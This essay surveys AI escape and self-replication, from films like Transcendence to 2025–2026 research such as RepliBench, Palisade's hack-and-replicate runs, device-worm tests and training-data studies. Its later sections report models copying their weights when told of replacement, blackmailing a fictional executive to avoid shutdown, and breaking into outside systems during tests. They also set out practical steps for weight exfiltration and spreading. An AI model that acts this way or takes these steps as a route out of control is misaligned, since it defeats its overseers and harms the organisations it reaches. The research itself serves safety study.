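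If the upload took up 100 trillion bytes, as Jobe might have, it would have had to send 25 trillion bits a second to transfer itself in thirty-two seconds. ViaSat-1, the communications satellite with the greatest capacity in 2014, could carry about 140 billion bits a second for all its customers combined. An ordinary satellite subscriber could send perhaps three million bits a second, or 12 megabytes in thirty-two seconds. At that rate, sending the whole mind would have taken more than eight years.

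A small program could have gone first and fetched the rest of the upload later, as the Morris worm did, but RIFT destroys the computer that holds the rest. The upload would also have needed computers it could run on. It began on quantum processors stolen from a laboratory, but almost all the computers on the internet in 2014 were ordinary ones. Prisco writes that the upload copies itself to the cloud, meaning rented computers in data centres, and Pfister does not explain how it adapts to them.

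Paglen said in the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God* that a mind on the internet might use all the processing power there to increase its intelligence many times over. "That's really where he becomes immortal," he said. But in the film the upload soon wants money and a building of its own, so the computers it has reached are evidently not enough.

### Thirty-eight million dollars in a day

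RIFT's leader, Bree, tells Max that a company wholly owned by Evelyn has made $38 million in twenty-four hours. The upload earned it on the stock market. By 2014 computers were placing about half of the orders in American share trading, so a program could trade without attracting attention, but making so much so quickly would be much harder. If Evelyn had started with $100,000, the upload would have had to double her money about every three hours for a whole day.

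At Amazon's 2006 price, $38 million would have covered more than two years' rent on as many computers as P-1 captured. It would not have paid for a large data centre, which then cost the biggest internet companies hundreds of millions of dollars, so the upload must have kept making money after the first day.

It directs Evelyn to Brightwood, a run-down town in the desert. The Washington Times (2014) describes what they build there as a "remote, solar-powered cloud computing facility". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Transcendence* (2014) mentions an army of construction workers and miles of quantum processors underground. According to the film's production notes, which SAMDB reproduces, Evelyn hires local people to build the facility on her husband's instructions.

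The upload therefore needs Evelyn's consent for much longer than one night. A program that can copy itself across the internet still needs a person to legally own a company and meet the builders it hires. P-1 needed Gregory and Linda for the same reason. If Evelyn had changed her mind after the raid, the upload would have survived on the network, but it would have had to find other people to act for it, as Sobol's program does in *Daemon*.

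Once the upload has laboratories as well as processors, it spends two years working on medicine, energy and nanotechnology (machines too small to see). When Martin, a local man, is badly hurt, its machines heal him, make him far stronger and link his brain to the upload, which can then speak through him. High On Films says someone injured him deliberately to test the treatment. TV Tropes says two muggers beat him after RIFT distributed leaflets about human experiments. The second account fits better with the rest of the film, in which the upload avoids hurting people.

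RIFT posts a video of Martin lifting an 800-pound object, hoping to frighten the public. Baum notes that the video instead attracts volunteers who want the same treatment. This is the third time RIFT's plans have backfired, after the shooting that led to the upload and the raid that put it online.

Baum calls the upload's rise a fairly "soft takeoff", meaning its power grows slowly enough for people to respond. Construction takes time, even with unlimited money, and makes the upload much easier to find than a program scattered across other people's computers. The screenwriting site ScriptShadow reasonably asks why the army leaves such a dangerous place alone for so long and why the government sends only an FBI agent.

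### The virus in Evelyn's blood

The agent, Donald Buchanan, visits Brightwood with Joseph Tagger, the couple's old teacher. Tagger slips Evelyn a note telling her to run. The two men conclude that the upload is building an army, and the government begins working with RIFT, partly to have someone to blame if the attack goes wrong.

Evelyn leaves when she learns that the upload has been measuring her hormones without permission. By now it has spread to networked computers around the world, and its particles are travelling through the air and water. Max, who has joined RIFT, tells her that the particles are copying themselves and that the machine will cover the planet by the following summer.

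Buchanan first prepares to shut down the internet and cut the power to every networked hard drive. Max instead proposes a virus that will erase anything containing the upload's code. To get that code, RIFT shoots and captures Martin and keeps him in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so the upload cannot reach him. He begs them to let him reconnect and heal, but they refuse, and he dies.

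To get the virus into the upload, Evelyn has Max inject it into her bloodstream, expecting the upload to copy it along with her mind. At Brightwood she finds Will in a new body that the upload has printed. He recognises the virus at once. The attackers shell the site, destroying much of its power supply and fatally wounding Evelyn, and Bree threatens to kill Max unless Will accepts the virus. Will explains that he has enough power to heal Evelyn or to upload the virus, but not both. She asks him to save Max, so he uploads the virus.

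The attackers' plan to deceive the upload fails, and it dies because it consents. Baum concludes that the upload was "in complete control of the outcome". Nobody in *Transcendence* can hunt down the upload's copies the way Pollack and Erythrina hunted down DON.MAC's, so the attackers depend on the upload to remove itself.

The choice between healing Evelyn and loading the virus makes sense only if both depend on Brightwood's equipment. A program running on computers all over the world would have plenty of electricity elsewhere, and copying a virus takes very little.

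The virus also causes a worldwide blackout. The production notes describe the upload "merging with every hard drive in the world", so erasing everything that contains its code would erase much of the software that runs telephones and power stations. The damage lasts far longer than the outage in *True Names*. Three years later, people in Boston get around by bicycle, though some telephones work.

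Such a long collapse is hard to believe. Engineers could have reinstalled software from discs and tapes that were never connected to a network, and power companies have procedures for restarting a grid after a total failure. Large organisations in *The Shockwave Rider* make back-up copies, but nobody in *Transcendence* seems to have done so beforehand, even though the FBI knows what is coming.

Some of the particles survive even this. In the last scene Max visits the Casters' garden in Berkeley, where Will once put up copper mesh to block telephone signals. Max sees a drop of water fall from a sunflower and clean a puddle of oil, and realizes that some particles have survived behind the mesh. The kind of isolation that could have contained the upload at the start now protects what is left of it. TV Tropes objects that a Faraday cage has to be almost completely closed, and a copper fence with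 no roof would not keep out radio signals.

### Whether it was Will

Max warns from the beginning that Evelyn can create only a digital approximation of her husband. His doubts grow when the upload asks for financial data soon after waking. It also answers a question about its self-awareness exactly as PINN once did, by asking whether the questioner can prove his own. That could be Will's joke or a sign that PINN is the one answering. Even if the recording of Will's mind was perfect, the upload may no longer be him after two years of rewriting and expanding itself.

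The upload's last decision is the best evidence on the other side. Max tells Bree that the machine has no human emotions and will not care whether she kills him. The upload then gives up its own life, and the chance to save Evelyn's, so that Max can live. A program that had only pretended to be Will to get computers would have had no reason to do this.

Pfister favours this reading. In CinemaBlend's *Transcendence Director Explains The Twist Ending*, he says of Will that "everything he does is for her" and adds that Max failed to see it. Evelyn had always wanted technology to repair the environment, and the particles are cleaning the water when Max takes them for an invasion.

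The sacrifice shows that the upload cared about the same people as Will, though not that Will himself survived, because an accurate enough copy would have made the same choice. Minsky left the same question open in his afterword to *True Names*. But Evelyn and Max mainly need to know how the upload will behave, and by the end they have good evidence that it would have behaved like Will.

### Whether the upload was dangerous

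Will's defenders can point to two years in which he heals the sick, cleans rivers and kills nobody, even when people shoot at his followers. Maharbiz thought "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". According to ScriptShadow, Paglen's script was more violent and included a battle in which Will's enhanced followers throw tanks. ScriptShadow suspects Pfister removed the fighting so that Will could turn out to be good, though he may simply have wanted to save money.

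But Will also links people's brains to his own, monitors his wife's body and releases particles into the world's air and water without asking anyone. He could have explained what the particles did and waited for an answer. In the production notes, Johnny Depp, who plays him, says Will has the world's best interests at heart but has become so powerful that it may be too late to stop him. Morgan Freeman, who plays Tagger, says nobody should have that much power, however good they are.

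These two readings are compatible. Will is probably benevolent, but he is dangerous because nobody could correct him if he made a mistake or changed. Pollack faced the same problem with Erythrina, whose scruples he trusted but could not guarantee. The characters in *Transcendence* know even less, since a hostile program would also have spent its first two years healing people if it needed time to build.

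Baum also considers at length whether they should have destroyed him. He argues that people need electronics to settle space, and that humanity could last many orders of magnitude longer there than on Earth, where it has at most about a billion years. Will was already moving toward settling space and, as far as anyone could tell, doing good. Baum concludes that the characters made the wrong decision if the loss of electronics was permanent, but the right one if it was temporary, because they gained time to think and would be more careful with the next AI.

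The second case is much more likely, because the virus erased software and the people who knew how to make computers were still alive. Baum's preference for Will in the first case also depends on his estimate that Will would more likely than not have kept improving the world, but two good years are limited evidence for a decision that would affect billions.

### Making the film

Paglen's wife, a computer scientist, paid for university by working on language-processing software. In the Writers Guild of America West's *Finding Transcendence*, he recalls years of conversations with her and her friends about consciousness and computers. He had long wanted to write about the first man to upload himself. Then the producer Annie Marter asked whether he had heard of the singularity, Vinge's term for the point when technology surpasses human intelligence. To make the idea easier to relate to, he asked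 himself how far he would go to save his wife.

He and Marter sold the story to Straight Up Films, and in 2012 the script appeared on the Black List, an annual survey of popular unproduced screenplays. Pfister had won an Oscar as the cinematographer of Christopher Nolan's *Inception* but had never directed a feature. He wrote eight more drafts without a credit, and Nolan became an executive producer.

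Before filming, Pfister flew Carmena and Maharbiz to Los Angeles, where they went through the script line by line for ten hours, according to the Portland Press Herald. One problem was how to show the recording of Will's brain, which would require opening his skull. They looked for something that seemed invasive but was acceptable in a film for teenagers.

*Transcendence* cost at least $100 million. It opened fourth in the United States and Canada, earning $10.9 million in its first weekend, and eventually took $23 million there and about $103 million worldwide. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the film lost money, although Prisco writes that it recovered its investment. Estimates of the loss range from about $35 million to $100 million.

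Rotten Tomatoes counted 228 reviews of *Transcendence* and rated 19 per cent of them favourable. Metacritic gave the film 42 out of 100, and audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it a C+. The Washington Times called it "deeply silly". ScriptShadow, who had liked the script, blamed Pfister for flat performances and thought every character seemed bored. A *Sight & Sound* review (BFI, 2014) called the story classic Frankenstein, and therefore both predictable and relevant. Richard Roeper of the *Chicago Sun-Times*, however, gave the film an A.

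Prisco suspects that many critics disliked the film's suggestion that uploading might be a good thing. That is doubtful, because most of the complaints were about the plot and the acting.

### What scientists thought of it

Pfister told the Dallas Observer that he had asked scientists whether people could upload a mind and whether it would contain emotion. Most answered, "I don't see why not," which is much weaker than a prediction. Carmena told Sloan Science and Film that he did not know whether uploading even a monkey's brain was possible. He said laboratories could translate the activity of some neurons into the movement of an arm or a cursor, but uploading consciousness was a huge leap from there. He and Maharbiz had also worked on a paper about recording every neuron in a mouse's brain, and the technology fell well short of that.

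Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who also advised Pfister, was more optimistic and thought a digital entity might gain some form of consciousness in as little as thirty years. But a computer could become conscious without anyone copying a human brain into it, so his estimate gives little support to the film's idea of uploading a mind.

Uploading a person is still far beyond what anyone can do. According to MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools. In the film, Evelyn has only a few weeks to upload a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

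The nanotechnology drew stronger criticism. Maharbiz said the film's depictions violated "tons of laws of thermodynamics" because, for example, rebuilding the solar panels as quickly as the particles do would take an enormous amount of power. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Prisco quotes, thought the first part of the film was very good but the part set two years later was more like a 1950s potboiler.

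### The article by Hawking and colleagues

*Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an article published in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, warned that *Transcendence* made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". Hawking wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The article had first appeared in April, since Wei quoted it on the 22nd in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

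Hawking and colleagues argue that no physical law prevents people from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain. Such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good suggested in 1965, and become far more intelligent than its makers. It might then outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They write that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all.

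They compared the situation to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet they thought it was treating AI more or less that way. They said there was little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

One of the four institutes they named was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A university notice (Moss, 2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of its advisory board. The three therefore had an interest in more support for this research, though they may well have joined because they were already worried. The appeal to physics shows only that such machines are possible, not when they might be built. The comparison with aliens who have announced their arrival makes the timing sound more certain than the argument allows.

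Russell called some of the film's technical details "a non-starter" but considered superhuman AI quite possible, and he wanted researchers to take seriously that they might succeed in building it. The article's argument does not depend on uploading, because a machine built from scratch could be just as hard to control. The article does not discuss how such a machine would get onto the internet, or why someone like Evelyn might want to connect it.

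## Newer stories and tests of real AI models since 2014

In Joss Whedon's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), released a year after *Transcendence*, an AI escapes much more quickly. The film also reached a much larger audience, taking $1.4 billion at the box office. Tony Stark and Bruce Banner find an artificial intelligence inside an alien gem and secretly use it to finish Ultron, a program Stark wants to defend the Earth. Ultron wakes while nobody is watching and concludes that saving the Earth means exterminating humanity. It attacks J.A.R.V.I.S., the program that runs Stark's laboratory, and leaves through the internet, with no air gap or other barrier to stop it.

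Ultron then builds an army of robot bodies. It also tries to get nuclear launch codes, but J.A.R.V.I.S., which has survived by scattering itself across the internet, keeps changing them. The heroes load J.A.R.V.I.S. into an artificial body, creating a new character, Vision. In the last battle Vision drives Ultron off the internet, so the heroes only have to destroy its robots one by one. Pollack and Erythrina needed most of the world's computers to do this to DON.MAC, and they caused a depression. Vision does it almost at once without damaging anything else, and Whedon does not explain how.

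### Trapping the Entity

In Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity has already spread everywhere when the story begins. It can enter banks, spy agencies and military networks and change what people see on their screens. In the first film's opening minutes, it shows the crew of a Russian submarine an attacker that isn't there. They fire a torpedo, which turns round and sinks their submarine. P-1 killed Burke in a similar way, by changing what an air traffic controller saw. American intelligence officials can no longer trust their databases, so they fill a room with typists who copy the records onto paper.

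Searching every computer for the Entity would be hopeless, so the agent Ethan Hunt looks for its original source code and the data vault it needs. The Entity cannot alter the source code, which is in the wreck of the submarine, out of reach of any network. The vault, in South Africa, would protect the Entity during the nuclear war it plans to start. Skynet takes no such precaution in *Terminator 3*. Hunt's team reach the vault first and use the source code and malware to trick the Entity into entering a small storage device, which a thief named Grace pulls out within a fraction of a second.

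The Entity could believably take the bait, since P-1 also gave up the safety of many machines for one secure building. But the trap works only if the Entity leaves no copy behind, as Jobe left none when he escaped VSI's mainframe. The Entity is in every network on Earth, so it would have to delete itself from all of them, and it has no good reason to.

President Joe Biden watched the first of these films at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. In *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press story, Boak and O'Brien (2023) quote Reed as saying that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed did not credit the film with the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023, though popular retellings sometimes do. The same story also describes months of meetings with scientists, executives and civil society groups, and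 Biden's alarm at voice cloning and at fake pictures of himself and his dog.

The order required developers of the most powerful models to report what they had found about "self-replication or propagation". But leading AI companies had already promised the White House on 21 July 2023 that they would look for self-replication. The film had opened in American cinemas only nine days earlier, so officials must have been negotiating that promise before its release. The film may have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but the idea in the government's documents did not come from it.

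Some newer stories specify what an escaping AI has to take with it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a nonfiction book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a fictional story in the middle about an AI named Sable. To escape, Sable has to get its weights onto computers that its makers don't control, as a real model would.

### What a model would need

P-1 could read and rewrite its own instructions, but a language model normally cannot read its own weights. They are in the memory of the computer that runs it, and the model only receives and produces text. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) begins with this obstacle. If the model works as an agent, meaning that other software carries out the commands it writes, and it has access to the file that holds its weights, it can copy that file like any other.

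The paper also explores replication without access to the weights. A model writes out the code and training text from which a second model can learn to write the same code and text. This follows von Neumann, who reasoned that a self-reproducing machine must use a description of itself twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into it. The first experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, trained only to repeat the cycle. Copying the weights file is far easier for a large model, which would otherwise have to pass on everything it had learned.

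A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit a second, so moving the file is not the main difficulty. P-1 might have needed 83 minutes for each of its copies in 1974. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, the terabyte would take more than four and a half days, long enough for somebody to notice.

The receiving computer is a much greater obstacle. P-1 could run on almost any 360 it captured, but a large modern model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. An H100, a specialised chip that many data centres use for AI, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least thirteen of them. An ordinary computer could keep the file on its disk and read it piece by piece, but at three gigabytes a second, one pass through the file would take five and a half minutes. A model that used all its weights would need a full pass for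 every token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Many newer models use only part of their weights for each token and would be faster, but still far too slow on most computers connected to the internet.

The largest models are probably bigger than a terabyte. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates that some have more than five trillion weights. At one byte per weight, five trillion weights would fill the memory of 63 H100s and take eleven hours to send at the same speed.

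A model could rent the chips. Companies usually install H100s in groups of eight, so the terabyte model would need sixteen. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a common price in 2025, they would cost about $29,000 a month. The model would have to earn or steal that money and compete with other customers for the chips. It could also break into a data centre, but chips this expensive rarely stand idle, and their owners watch how customers use them. People noticed Morris's worm because it slowed down their computers, which were far cheaper than these chips.

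Some agents could spread without copying their model's weights. OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model act on a user's computer, keeps an agent's character and memories in text files of around 50 kilobytes, which would cross a gigabit connection in less than a thousandth of a second. The copy could then pay a company to run the model, but the company could stop every copy by closing its accounts, so the agent would be no more independent than any other customer.

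### Measuring the parts

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication by AI models. They divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the system that holds them, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping that copy running for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks covering these abilities, grouped into 20 families, and tested five leading models on them.

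The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. An escaping program might not get ten attempts, since a failed one can alert somebody.

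The models did fairly well at renting computers and copying weights past simple protections. They did worse at passing computing providers' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, though all were improving quickly. Their tests measured each ability separately, and a model with an even chance at each of the four stages would get through all of them only about 6 per cent of the time.

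### From one machine to the next

A year later, a test combined the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told a model, in a single written instruction, to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. They did the work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. The target computer had a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit and no other defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

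| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
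| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models instead installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, because their own weights belong to Anthropic and OpenAI and were never on the test computers. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure skill at this task, not whether those models could get out of their makers' data centres.

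The rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate falls from 19 to 7 per cent, because it refused in 77 of its 124 runs. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6, which refused only four times, still reaches 73 per cent.

Most of the models found it easier to break into the target than to copy the weights. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but the second agent it launched to do the copying found the weights file in only 26 per cent. Gregory Burgess had the opposite experience in *The Adolescence of P-1*, where his program spread almost by itself once it could take over a supervisor.

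Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one powerful AI chip, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and started a copy of itself there. That copy went on to the third, and another copy reached the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next computer. In separate trials, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying those rates gives a complete chain about once in a thousand attempts.

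A few of the agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first computer, although nobody had suggested it. It is strange to speak of a public model's weights escaping, because they have been outside from the start. The remaining step is to find computers that can run them.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Cambridge, built a worm that spread through a test network of Linux computers, Windows computers and small connected devices. It used the captured machines to run an openly available language model, which worked out a separate attack for each new target. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the weaknesses they exploit stops it. The variety of computers that limited Morris's worm would be less of an obstacle to a worm that can adapt, but each new computer must still contribute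 enough computing power to keep the model running.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's security researchers studied the cheap devices that people leave connected at home. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from spreading across smart ovens and television boxes. To test whether such devices could run a useful model, the researchers bought fifteen Android television boxes with four gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 per box. They split Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion weights, into pieces and ran one piece on each box.

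It worked at 0.39 tokens a second, a figure Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, takes from the full paper. At that speed, a hundred-word paragraph takes nearly six minutes. Vinge's Mailman was slow for the same reason, and it showed that a slow mind can still be dangerous if nobody expects a quick answer. But a model split like this depends on all fifteen boxes, so it loses a piece if a family unplugs one.

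In another experiment the researchers put an AI worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and instructed it to set up a working model on the rest. According to Nolan, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, was the only openly available one to complete every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When they left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress and expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

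The researchers expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in two months, provided there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody intervened. People would have far more time to respond than they had with Slammer, but there would be no central computer to turn off, and few households know how to check a television box for infection.

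Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the models, that the instructions told them to spread and that the simulated devices did not ask for a password. These objections are fair. The researchers treat their result as an upper limit because of the missing password, and they write that they do not yet have a full rogue replicator. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its title, which is that the hardware is just good enough and that the best open models can spread to devices that do not ask for a password.

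Saxton ran a more modest test on the small computer that controls the lights at home. A Gemma model with a billion weights fitted easily into its four gigabytes. Saxton allowed the model to control three devices, but it also tried to switch on a fourth, a garage light that doesn't exist. A worm that made mistakes like this would often break its own copies, but it could survive losing most of them if it made enough.

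### Whether a model would try

All these tests measure what a model can do when told to. There is less evidence on whether it would do so unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves while managing a group of computers under pressure. In another experiment, leading models sometimes tried to copy what they took to be their weights after reading that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two similar tests. In one, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. The other adds an automatic process that regularly shuts down parts of the service.

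When a model copies itself in such a test, the result is hard to interpret, because engineers routinely start extra copies to keep a busy service running. Copying becomes an escape only if the model ignores a limit on where or how often it may do this. Ryan's novel presents the same difficulty, since P-1's conduct also began with a reasonable instruction to find more storage.

AI companies have reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own, but the 2024 version made this ability only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the list of thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities that can delay a release to a research category. Air and colleagues, who record these changes, also reported that self-replication scores rose from 6 to 81 per cent within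 one family of models in nine months.

In July 2026, models reached computers that their testers had not meant them to reach. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies, and that Anthropic then disclosed unauthorised access by three of its own models during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's model got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models did not need to do this, because the test computers were already connected after a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real organisations as part of the exercise.

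These models sent commands to the computers they entered but, like Leinster's Joe, stayed where they were, and their makers could still turn them off. The Anthropic case does resemble Angelo's missed maintenance line in *The Lawnmower Man*, though. Anthropic's testers believed there was an air gap, but nobody had checked, and the models had no reason to doubt it either.

### Stories as training data

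Language models learn from text that includes novels, film scripts, plot summaries and decades of arguments about them. According to what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, an AI that learns to predict the next words of a story has to learn how the characters would behave, and some of those characters are robots and rogue computers. Later training teaches the AI to play a helpful assistant, but it may still be able to play the other characters.

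Concern about this grew after an experiment in which models could blackmail people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes one version, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a company's e-mail, finds that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and writes the executive a threatening message. The company and the executive were fictional. Anthropic said in its original report that it had deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals and knew of no such case in real use.

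In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. In their view, this training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations in which a model could act, so the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way. They think it probably learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such stories. They also considered whether Anthropic's later training had rewarded bad behaviour by accident, and concluded that it mostly had not.

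Part of the researchers' evidence is that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name. They also found that models misbehaved less after training on 14 million tokens of newly written stories about AIs that behave well, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

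Some other training methods were more efficient than stories. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in situations much like the tests, reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical problems, worked equally well. Because explaining the reasons helped so much, the original misconduct may have come as much from a gap in the model's training as from a bad influence.

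The study shows that good stories can improve a model. It is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the damage, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained without science fiction.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made something closer to that comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first received ordinary text from the web. The second received text with documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000 removed; these made up more than 9 per cent of the main collection. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models thousands of situations with two possible actions,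 one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 31 per cent without the documents about AI, 51 per cent with extra bad examples and 9 per cent with extra good ones. On subjects the artificial documents had not covered, the rates were 40, 22, 40 and 6 per cent, in the same order. The extra bad examples made no difference on those subjects, while the good ones helped about as much.

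A model choosing at random between two options would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the third model had learned to prefer bad behaviour or only that it had lost a slight preference for good behaviour. The fall to 31 per cent is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But that writing included news, research papers and warnings from safety experts as well as fiction, and the artificial documents were a similar mixture. The results don't show how much of the harm came from novels and films, or whether an essay about the danger of AI is less harmful to a model than *The Terminator*.

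All four models were then trained to act as assistants and tested with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on extra good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct, although some of their other ways of adding bad examples did lasting harm.

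A model can also start to talk like a film villain without being trained on any new stories. Quanta Magazine (2025) described how Jan Betley, of the research organisation Truthful AI, and colleagues trained models such as GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. One of the resulting models said that AIs should rule the world and that humans should be their slaves, although the code contained no such statements. The model may have drawn on characters in its earlier training data, and the flawed code may only have made it more likely to imitate that kind of character. If so, removing the code would have been enough to prevent these statements, but the model might still have made similar ones in different words if the stories had been removed instead.

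### Whether escape stories help

Finn (2026), who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argues in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* that the training results are a reason to write different fiction. He thinks people have told their machines thousands of scary bedtime stories. The experiments support writing new stories more than removing old ones. Tice and colleagues got far better results by adding good examples than by removing bad ones, so novels such as *Neuromancer* need not be kept out of training data. But a novelist working alone is unlikely to make much difference, since the researchers had to generate nearly fifteen million documents.

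People disagree more sharply about how the stories affect human readers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI with a will to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about people than about language models. On this view, readers attribute the motives of an animal or a tyrant to a machine and then fear those motives. P-1 is a good example, since Ryan explicitly derives its mind from hunger and fear.

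In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) thinks that HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a better warning than Skynet because the danger may come from machines that do not understand people rather than from machines that turn against them. Hogan's TITAN, which nearly killed a party of surveyors while doing what they had asked, would be an equally good warning.

Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) argues that extinction stories draw attention away from people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Franzen wrote it in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Others suspect a commercial motive. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a report on Palisade's experiment, dismisses Anthropic's account of a model that escaped its test environment as "fearmongering-as-hype".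 The subtitle of Finn's *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) jokes that the singularity is near but the company's sale of shares is nearer.

Those who defend frightening stories argue that people do not act on a danger they cannot picture. Reed's account of Biden at Camp David is one small example. Researchers have also used vivid examples deliberately. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

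Vivid stories also make it easier to dismiss the danger as science fiction, as Hawking and colleagues warned in 2014. The blackmail test can be dismissed in the same way, because researchers wrote it as a drama to alarm people, and a model trained on dramas played its part. The Next Web argues that a model acting the villain does the same damage as one that means it. This is true whenever the model controls something real, as the organisations that Anthropic's models entered in July 2026 discovered, although those models were acting out a security exercise rather than a rebellion.

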